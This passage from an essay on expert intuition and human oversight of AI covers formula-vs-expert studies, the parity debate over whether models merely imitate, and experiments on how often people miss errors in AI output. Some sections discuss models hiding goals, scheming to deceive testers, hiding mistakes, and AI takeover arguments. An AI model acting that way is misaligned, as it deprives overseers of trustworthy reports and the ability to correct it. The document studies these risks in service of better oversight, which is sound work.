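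Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, ran a more thorough test with real assessments of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed each candidate, combining scores on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced only the way the scores were combined. They drew seven random positive weights, applied them to every candidate, and checked how well the totals predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance. They did this 10,000 times for each of three datasets. In a second version, they drew new weights for every candidate.

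| Correlation with job performance | Company A (231 people) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each person (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Simple sum of the seven scores | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

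The consistent random weights beat the experts in 77% of runs at Company A and in every run on the other two datasets. The margin at Company A was tiny, but at Company B the experts did only about as well as someone who changed the weights at random for each candidate. Yu and Kuncel had too few cases per psychologist to tell whether some were much better than others.

The random formulas relied heavily on human judgment. People had chosen seven qualities that matter in a manager, scored every candidate on them, and knew that a higher score was better. The experts' overall ratings were poor because they combined this information badly.

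Experts might still have an advantage when something unusual happens. A formula may predict that somebody will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who sees that the person has just broken a leg will know the prediction is wrong. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can notice such facts, but point out that these facts are rare by definition and that people tend to see them where they don't exist, so over many cases the false alarms cancel the benefit. This argument has less force where missing one rare case would be disastrous. A correlation across hundreds of ordinary job candidates is little evidence of whether a judge would catch the one who was going to steal all the company's money.

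### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The formula studies make experts look poor, while the chess and firefighting studies make them look impressive. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying its successes. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, an expert's intuition deserves trust if it meets two conditions:

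1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning that things the expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The expert has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose plenty of hands that they played well, but good play reliably improves the odds, so players can learn it. Long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think nobody could do well at this, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

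Feedback can also be misleading, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment. His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and became more confident with each correct prediction.

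Where both conditions hold, following patterns can be very accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program.

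Neither condition is about reasoning. Kahneman and Klein endorse Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If the nurses relied on recognition, that is no reason to doubt them, because they had seen many sick babies and soon found out which babies were ill. An expert who relies on patterns may judge well or badly, depending on where the patterns came from and whether they still apply.

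The conditions also help explain why formulas so often outperform experts. Clinical psychologists and hiring managers mostly deal with weak cues and find out late, or never, whether they were right. According to Kahneman and Klein, studies have not found experts missing strong, obvious cues that a formula uses. Formulas do better because statistics can detect weak relationships, which a formula then applies consistently. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that a model's advantage depended on whether the judge was an expert or a novice. But they excluded studies in which judges received feedback, reasoning that people seldom get it in real life. Their result therefore can't show how well experts do when they have a good opportunity to learn.

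Feedback doesn't always make people as accurate as a formula. In the ellipse experiment, people learned the correct value after every trial. Their accuracy reached 0.84, three times that of the psychologists diagnosing psychosis, but the simple sum reached 0.97.

Skill in one part of a job does not guarantee skill in the rest. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It makes overconfidence more likely, because neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends.

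Confidence is little help in finding that boundary. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he understood each one. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt that he understood the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on whether the information fits together, and weak, repetitive evidence fits together very well. Some professionals, such as engineers and weather forecasters, do seem to know their limits. They often decline to judge matters outside their field, and their work tends to give them clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

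### Which oversight tasks meet the conditions?

Kahneman and Klein wrote about doctors, firefighters and stock pickers. Applying their conditions to people who oversee AI is an extrapolation, but a fairly natural one, since an overseer also has to learn what good and bad work looks like. Whether overseers meet those conditions varies greatly with the task.

**Running code.** An overseer who predicts whether a program will work and then runs it learns the answer within seconds. After a few thousand programs, that person should be good at recognizing code that is about to crash. This is close to the chess player's situation. The main threat is that the patterns go out of date, since a programmer who has learned the typical mistakes of one AI system may find that its successor makes different ones. Running a program also tests only the inputs somebody tries. A security flaw may go unnoticed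 for months, and the reviewer who approved the code may never hear about it. The same overseer could be very good at spotting broken code and have no skill at spotting insecure code, yet feel equally sure about both.

Some parts of a long research report are easy to check, such as whether a number matches its source. It is much harder to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and reviewers rarely find out soon whether they judged correctly. A reviewer who approves a flawed report usually hears nothing more about it, and if the conclusion later turns out to be wrong, it may be unclear whether a careful reader should have noticed. Polished writing, like tidy code, is a poor guide to quality when an AI system produced it. A reviewer's overall impression of a long AI-written report probably deserves no more trust than a psychologist's overall impression of a job candidate.

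The research on formulas suggests a partial remedy. Reviewers could separately score whether the sources exist, whether the method fits the question and whether the calculations are right, and then add up the scores. Dawes thought people were good at scoring separate factors like these. But the total wouldn't reflect a fatal flaw that nobody thought to put on the list, so a reviewer should still be able to reject a report outright.

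**Claims about a model's hidden goals.** An overseer may have to judge whether an AI system that behaves well in tests has another goal that it would pursue if nobody were watching. Such a goal might leave signs that a person could learn to recognize, but we can't assume that it does. The second condition is even less likely to be met, because overseers almost never find out whether they were right about a real system. If a system behaves well only while people are watching, every observation will seem to confirm that it is safe, and the overseer will be in much the same position as the typhoid doctor.

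Researchers can create practice cases by training a model to have a specific goal and asking overseers to find it. Overseers then learn whether they were right, although the signs of a planted goal may differ from those of a goal that arose by accident. Without such practice, an overseer's sense that a system is honest is very weak evidence.

Developers also cannot simply replace the overseer with a formula. According to Kahneman and Klein, a trustworthy formula needs, among other things, suitable variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Automated tests of code come reasonably close to meeting these requirements. But developers have no reliable measure of the outcome for hidden goals, and AI systems change from one release to the next.

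### Losing the practice

Goldberg saw an advantage in his models: once a formula had captured an expert's judgment, the expert was free to do something else. Kahneman and Klein, however, want people to keep supervising any formula that replaces human judgment, in case it stops working. These aims conflict if supervisors need practice to be any good, because an expert who has moved on to something else gradually loses the skill needed to check the formula.

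Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) apply this worry to current systems in *Position*, a paper on how much understanding people must keep to oversee AI. They argue that people used to learn a task by constructing solutions, which meant deciding what to assume, testing awkward cases and noticing what was missing. When an AI system delivers finished work, its users skip those steps and only have to decide whether the result looks plausible, so they stop checking when an answer sounds right. Better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a system that seldom fails gives its users few failures to learn from.

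Lin and colleagues propose that people overseeing an AI system need to keep three abilities: finding errors in work that looks plausible, reconstructing the reasoning under time pressure, and recognizing when to stop and call for help. They do not think overseers must be able to do all the work by hand. A software developer, for example, can forget the details of a programming language and still understand how a program might fail. But Lin and colleagues argue that a person below some minimum level of understanding may go on approving the system's actions without being able to govern them.

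This argument is not based on an experiment. Its central mechanism is plausible, because Kahneman and Klein's second condition implies that people who stop practicing will stop improving, and they may well get worse. The prediction that oversight will collapse suddenly at a threshold is harder to accept. Skill might fade steadily for years while the AI system compensated, and the first serious failure would then make the gradual loss look sudden.

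Kahneman and Klein cite experiments from around 2000 in which operators grew more passive when an algorithm was in charge. This doesn't show that the operators lost their understanding of the task, which Lin and colleagues point out is a different problem from inattention. An alarm can bring back a person's attention but not their understanding. To measure lasting loss, researchers would have to test overseers without AI help before and after months of relying on it, and compare them with similar people who had kept doing the work themselves.

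If the loss is real, employers could slip programs with known faults into a reviewer's ordinary work and reveal the answer as soon as the reviewer has decided. This would restore both the practice and the prompt feedback, at least for the kinds of fault that people already know how to plant.

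## If people also follow patterns, can AI be faulted for only imitating?

A common objection to favorable alignment claims is that a language model only reproduces the words of a well-behaved agent. A model asked why doctors should not lie to patients will give sensible reasons, but its training text contained many people giving those reasons, so the answer may show only that the model can produce more text of the same kind. The evidence on expertise weakens this objection, because people also owe much of their good judgment to learned patterns they cannot fully explain.

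Some critics base the objection on how models behave. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments underneath. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, about a Nature paper he wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. He separates moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of morally relevant considerations. The Nature paper mentions models that sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, suggests that alignment training teaches them the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally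 leads to it, and calls this moral ventriloquism. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), however, argues that recent papers have overstated the evidence against the models.

Experiments can settle that dispute, at least in principle. Other critics base the objection on what a model is. They argue that a system that learned to predict the next word cannot understand or value anything, however well it behaves. A comparison with people might answer this objection.

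### The parity reply

The reply asks for parity, meaning the same standard for people and machines:

1. People produce much of their conduct, including skilled and decent conduct, by following learned patterns.
2. People nevertheless have understanding and values.
3. So following learned patterns does not by itself rule out understanding or values.
4. So an AI system's reliance on learned patterns does not by itself show that it lacks them.

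The reply requires only the modest claim that people rely on recognition. The nurses who sensed that a baby was developing an infection relied on it, and nobody concludes that they knew nothing about sick babies. Chater's more radical thesis, that people have no hidden beliefs or motives, weakens the reply because it casts doubt on the premise that people have values. Someone who accepted the thesis could treat people and machines equally by denying that either has values.

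Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, dispute the claim that a model is "just a next-token predictor" (a token is a word or part of one). They answer that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, so by the same logic people are "just next-child producers". The joke's serious point is that a simple objective can produce a complicated system if doing well at it takes complicated abilities. People wrote most of the text that models learn to predict, and they wrote it for reasons, so a model might predict better if it represented those reasons. The claim is also out of date for most models, since developers train them further with human ratings and automatic rewards for correct answers.

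Gilestro complains in *The Mimicry Trap* that critics discount a model's performance because its training data contained similar material, although nobody discounts an expert's knowledge for having come from books. Some of this suspicion is fair, because passing an exam proves less when the student or model has already seen it, but the remedy in both cases is to set a new exam.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the most careful version of the reply in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that "it only predicts the next word" would make it unnecessary to explain a model's behavior by beliefs or reasoning only if the two explanations competed, so that accepting one meant rejecting the other, and the explanation from word prediction was better.

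Explaining behavior as word prediction and explaining it as reasoning are often compatible. A neuroscientist can explain a person's reach for a glass in terms of nerve cells, and most people would still say the person reached for it because of thirst. Similarly, predicting the last word of a logical argument is itself a logical task, so a model might have learned some logic to do it. Knowing that a model predicts words also doesn't help predict which problems it will get wrong, because the description fits both a model that has learned to reason and one that has only matched surface wording.

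Grzankowski and colleagues allow an exception. If a model says it feels pain, its training on human descriptions of pain plausibly explains the statement completely. The same may be true when a model says it means well. Its training text contains many such statements, and raters probably liked them, so the model would be likely to make them whether or not they were true. The parity reply therefore gives little support to alignment claims that depend on what a model says about itself.

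Grzankowski and colleagues call their position modest inflationism. They think it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs and desires to a model in an undemanding sense, roughly that it has internal states that represent things and affect what it does. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency. The claim that a model has good character seems to depend on at least one of these.

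### Excusing a model's mistakes

The parity between people and models also affects how to interpret failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily, while anthropocentric bias is dismissing an ability because it works in an unfamiliar way, or holding models to standards that people would not meet either.

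*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives an example of the second error. An earlier study had found that people handled the grammar of sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than models did. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a model's method is shallow merely because people use a different one. For example, a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person has ever added that way.

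People also make mistakes that look like pure pattern-matching. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to how language models answer an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". Models correctly answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, but some gave the same answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother was dead. This error doesn't prove that models can't reason, since nobody draws that conclusion about people from the Moses error.

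These excuses are reasonable when the question is what a model is capable of, but much weaker when the question is whether to rely on it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, but an alignment claim has to cover conditions that are far from ideal. A model that tells the truth in one question format may in some sense be competent at honesty and still mislead people in another format.

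### Where the comparison with people breaks down

In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title term for the belief that human thought works like a language model, and considers this belief a bias. People may come to believe it because language models write like them, but the inference is invalid because different processes can produce similar sentences. Capraro suspects that people may also be reading too much into research on introspection, including Nisbett and Wilson's review and the experiment with swapped photographs. Capraro acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is, and accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine, as models do.

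This does not refute the four-step argument, which includes no claim that people and models work the same way. It does rule out extending the argument to conclude that, because both follow patterns, whatever is true of a person who gives a good answer must also be true of a model that gives the same answer.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the comparison because he thinks autocomplete describes only part of human thinking. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had argued that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only by understanding what people are saying. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, Gelman (2023) replied that much of his own work is a sort of autocomplete. In research meetings, a colleague describes a problem and he says what it reminds him of, which is often useful but takes little understanding. When he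 gets stuck or notices something interesting, he has to concentrate and work through the logic. He likens the difference to that between jogging and running. If Gelman is right, people may deserve credit for understanding because of this deliberate reasoning, whereas the parity reply compares AI with their more automatic thinking.

One commenter on the post answered that careful reasoning may feel different without being different. Gelman's evidence is only introspective, but long multiplication also supports the distinction between the two ways of working. The distinction is probably real, but it no longer separates people from machines very well. Gelman was writing in 2023 about chatbots that answered straight away, and developers have since trained models to work through a problem in writing first. Millière and Rathkopf describe cases in which the same model fails when it is allowed only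 a little of this written work and succeeds when it is allowed more.

Other critics argue that a model lacks contact with the world. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. He also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached verdicts similar to the people's, but the models' justifications drew on patterns in language, while the people referred to facts, past events and experience. Quattrociocchi concludes that models cannot form beliefs or check what they say against the world.

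The experiment only weakly supports such a strong conclusion, because it compares the reasons that people and models gave, and people's stated reasons are a poor guide to what produced their judgments. An AI agent that runs a program and reads the error message is also checking its work against something other than memorized text. Cognitive scientists still dispute whether a mind needs a body, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out in discussing consciousness.

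Capraro also notes that people have to live with the consequences of what they say, a difference that matters more for trust. A surveyor who approves a dangerous building may feel ashamed, lose clients and end up in court. These consequences give the surveyor a reason to be careful even with a building unlike any they have seen before. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but it is unclear whether that prospect makes the model more careful. It might instead make the model hide its mistakes.

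### From one situation to the next

Even if everyone accepted the parity reply and agreed that models have real beliefs and values, this wouldn't support the claim that models are aligned, because con artists have real beliefs and values too. Hussain and colleagues say they are not making a positive case that models think. A favorable alignment claim would need that case, and would also need to show that the model's values are acceptable and will keep guiding it when nobody is checking. Accepting that models have real values would also raise a concern, since a system with goals of its own could have bad ones.

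Trusting a person mostly means expecting their good conduct to continue in situations nobody has seen them in. Past conduct alone can't guarantee this. Take two rules:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*
- *g*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

Two rules, *f* and *g*, both give 1, 2 and 3 when *x* is 1, 2 and 3, but when *x* is 4, *f* gives 4 and *g* gives 10. Someone who had seen only the first three results could not know which rule had produced them, and learning that both were rules would not help. In the same way, a person and a model can behave identically in every familiar case and differ in the next one, because different training produced their habits.

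Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, centered a December 2025 talk on this issue. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems strange, inhuman drives, and that superintelligent systems with such drives will take over the world. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange. But he says that calling a system alien basically means that it will behave oddly on some inputs unlike those in its training. It takes further argument to show that it will behave oddly on the inputs that matter, and that the result will be catastrophic. An image classifier may label a subtly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, which no person would do, and still be reliable enough on ordinary new pictures.

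*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the essay behind the talk, also appeals to parity. Human behavior comes from a complex tangle of heuristics too, so finding such a tangle inside a model proves little. Carlsmith would look instead at whether the model's overall pattern of behavior differs from a human's in practice in dangerous ways. He imagines someone who is not quite honest but "shmonest", and so rejects a slightly different set of statements as lies. That person might be perfectly safe to deal with. The difference is more worrying in a system that pursues a long-term goal and searches hard for ways around its own rules, because it may find the cases where honesty and shmonesty diverge.

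On this view, good behavior in new situations is real evidence, and Carlsmith criticizes people who learn from a model's failures but not from its successes. But he adds that tests are less informative if the model becomes much more capable just as it gets new powers, since the testers in effect examined a different system. Tests can also mislead badly if the model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well to deceive the people studying it. Developers would have to rule out scheming in some other way before trusting their predictions.

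Experience with people is only a rough guide to how a model's traits are related. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards one trait at a time, using 50 examples, and measured how their other traits changed. The study covered 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. If models resembled people, training one trait should have most increased the traits closely linked to it in people. Predictions made this way had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual changes, compared with 0.71 for predictions based on how the other models changed after the same training.

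Some of the exceptions were undesirable. Training the models to cooperate made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. Training them in virtue ethics made them more spiteful. The individual figures may not hold up, because Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and trait only once and used an automated judge to score the answers. But cooperativeness in people tends to go with kindness, so an employer who hired somebody for being cooperative would not expect to have to check for side effects like these.

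Larger comparisons also find that models and people diverge. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging who was to blame for an accident. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's answers. Answers from one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Larger and newer models came closer to people's answers, but they were improving much more slowly at this than at mathematics and coding. People and models also extend what they learn differently. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people readily generalized a made-up verb from its grammatical form, even when they had attached no meaning to it, while models relied more on meaning.

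None of these differences is a fault in itself, since many of Wu and colleagues' questions have no correct answer, and a model that copied people perfectly would copy their biases. But the differences make it less reliable to predict a model's next action by imagining a person who had said the same things.

### The same answer from a pharmacist and a chatbot

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacist whether a memory supplement works. The pharmacist says there is no good evidence for it and that the customer should save the money. A chatbot on the pharmacy's website gives another customer the same answer, word for word. Both answers are honest, and the pharmacy loses a sale each time.

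The pharmacist's customer can reasonably conclude a lot about her. In most people's experience, someone who gives up a sale to help a stranger is unlikely to hide a dangerous side effect. The pharmacist also has a license to lose and has to face her customers again. The customer could still be wrong about her, but the remaining questions are fairly specific, such as whether she earns commission on a rival product, whether she keeps up with the research, and whether she has been equally frank about her own mistakes.

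The chatbot's answer supports much less. Health websites give the same advice, so the model could have learned the wording without any general tendency to put customers before sales. Hunter and colleagues' results are also a warning against inferring one virtue from another. Before relying on it elsewhere, the pharmacy would want to try several things:

- Reword the question and change its format. The advice should stay the same.
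- Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the week, and details that should, such as a prescription for blood thinners. Only the second kind should affect the answer.
- Invent a supplement, with invented trial results, so that the model can't have seen the answer before.
- Instruct the chatbot to increase sales, and see whether it still tells the truth.
- Ask about a case in which the pharmacy itself made a mistake.

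May and his co-authors propose tests much like the first three, because a morally competent system should respond to relevant considerations and ignore the rest. The last two check whether the model stays honest when there is a reason to be dishonest. All five assume that the model isn't behaving well merely because it has detected a test, which is a harder problem for any alignment claim.

In some ways the chatbot is easier to investigate, because a tester can ask it a thousand versions of the question in an afternoon, each in a fresh conversation, whereas the pharmacist would soon notice the repetition. But if every branch uses the same chatbot, a single blind spot will affect all of their customers, while different pharmacists tend to make different mistakes. And when the company replaces the model, it will have to repeat most of the tests, even if the new model gives the same answer about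 the supplement.

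## How often do people miss errors in AI work?

Testing an AI system is only useful if somebody notices which of its answers are wrong. To measure how well people do this, researchers must know where the errors are, so they use questions with an answer key or plant errors in the work. They also need overseers who could not have done the job alone. Watching a surgeon correct an AI system's advice on surgery shows little about how well people will catch errors once the system knows more than they do.

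In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which an AI model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. This puts the participants in roughly the position of people overseeing a more knowledgeable system, except that the experts can tell them afterwards what they missed.

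Overall accuracy can be a misleading score. Suppose an AI system answers a share *m* of two-option questions correctly, and the overseer accepts a right answer with probability *a* and catches a wrong one with probability *d*. The overseer's accuracy is then:

*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · *d*

If a system is right a fraction *m* of the time, an overseer who approves everything will score *m* and catch no errors. To score higher, an overseer must be more than *m*/(1 − *m*) times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This is more than 3 times as likely if the system is right 75% of the time, and more than 99 times if it is right 99% of the time. An overseer can therefore catch many errors and still score lower than one who approves everything.

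### A hopeful start

The first test of sandwiching was *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. Participants answered four-option exam questions from many subjects, as well as questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with an Anthropic model that often made mistakes.

| Accuracy | Person alone | Model asked directly | Model with its best prompting | Person with model |
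|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Timed story questions | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

On both tasks, people and the model did clearly better together than either did alone. But these figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person in each group who had outscored the model without help, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, giving participants quick feedback that people overseeing real systems often lack. Confidence rose slightly faster than accuracy. On the exam questions, even answers the group gave with the highest possible confidence were wrong 19% of the time.

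Participants thought they had done well by cross-examining the model, for instance by asking about each option separately in a fresh conversation. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) checked the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*, they found that people sent more messages on average before a wrong answer to an exam question (5.6) than before a right one (4.5). A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

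A rough calculation shows what that strategy could achieve. Suppose each person either knew the answer to an exam question or guessed among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must have known about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer to everything else, and it was right 57% of the time, they would have scored a little over 75%, almost exactly their actual score. The match is probably partly luck, since questions that people find hard may be harder for the model too. The transcripts aren't decisive either, because people would also talk longer about hard questions if they were checking the answers properly. But the calculation shows that a person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person never catches an error on a question they couldn't already answer.

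The story questions are better evidence that participants really checked the model's answers. Hardly anyone could have known the correct answers in advance, and the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Some participants asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer and then searched the story for it. This works well when the overseer has the evidence at hand and can use the model's answer to find it.

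### Questioning the model, then researching the answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on subjects about which participants were likely to know little. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. (One passage of the 2025 paper lists the model as GPT-4, but its methods section and the shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), list it as GPT-3.5.) The researchers had already put the questions to the model directly, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

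Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer.

Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong. Participants answered correctly in 72 of these 192 cases, while tossing a coin would have given about 96. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time on questions the model had got right, so they also rejected many correct answers. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended in a correct answer despite the model's original error. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, the participant had caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. By that count, questioning exposed about a fifth of the model's 192 errors.

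These participants could not have relied on answering what they knew and deferring on the rest, because they were poor judges of what they knew. Even when they said they were doing more than guessing, their initial answers were right only 60% of the time.

Before questioning the model, half the participants also read arguments it had written for both answers. The arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the others). They did help on the questions the model had got wrong, apparently because reading both sides made people less inclined to adopt the model's own answer. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs repeating.

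The main experiment, which used GPT-4, gave overseers a better chance to catch errors. The 106 participants were freelancers who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

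The list may have failed because it was not very good. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, participants in both groups were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant who accepted a wrong legal answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Someone who looks up the claims in an AI system's answer will usually find that several are true, and may become surer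 of the conclusion even though there is a mistake elsewhere in the answer.

This is plausible, but rising confidence in wrong answers doesn't establish a bias. GPT-4 may have gone wrong on questions where the easiest material to find is misleading, and that material could also have misled people who never saw GPT-4's answer. A better test would compare how often people gave GPT-4's wrong answers with and without having seen them.

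Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the questions without AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing GPT-4's answers may have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores, bringing both closer to GPT-4's own. If so, a developer would gain little by adding more overseers who had all read the same AI answer first, because they would tend to share its mistakes.

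### Programs that pass their tests

Supervising an AI agent that writes software is very different from working on exam questions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the programs. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a silent defect, a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's balance. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

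Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished program 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Most of them had tried to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced every case step by step, and their counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

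| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the defect, but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested any particular requirement. Many people asked the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. One participant ran the test cases and automatic checks and assumed the program was correct because both passed.

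Experienced professionals describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, most of whom used coding agents daily. The developers often reviewed an agent's plan instead of its code, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the results for anything odd. When they knew little about a programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent. One had released a feature in a language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had read every line and "they looked legit." Others were stricter, and one approved nothing without understanding every line. The developers had good reasons to take shortcuts, since agents produce more code than anyone can comfortably read. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many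 errors were missed because of these habits.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would help people judge the work of an agent that looks things up on the web. The standard interface recorded every step the agent had taken, which people found exhausting to read. The new one listed the requirements of the task, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, stated the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve people judged four results with each interface, two right and two wrong.

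Accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface to 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer right results. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds rather than 271. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though the size of that increase is very uncertain with so few people. One likely cause of the increase is that the new interface showed a green check mark whenever the agent assessed a requirement as met, even if that assessment was wrong.

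| Experiment | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Questioning GPT-3.5 (Recchia and colleagues) | 120 of 192 (63%) |
| Silent defects in code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 43 of 71 (61%) |
| Results of web research (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 22 of 48 (46%) |

The education experts mentioned at the start caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI tool's assessments, which is in the same range. So people in these experiments missed about half the errors or more. These results don't estimate how often people miss errors in everyday use, because the researchers chose errors that were hard to see, and detection rates varied greatly with the difficulty. In the Python study, participants fixed the billing defect 75% of the time and the defect in another task only 8% of the time.

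### Where help has worked

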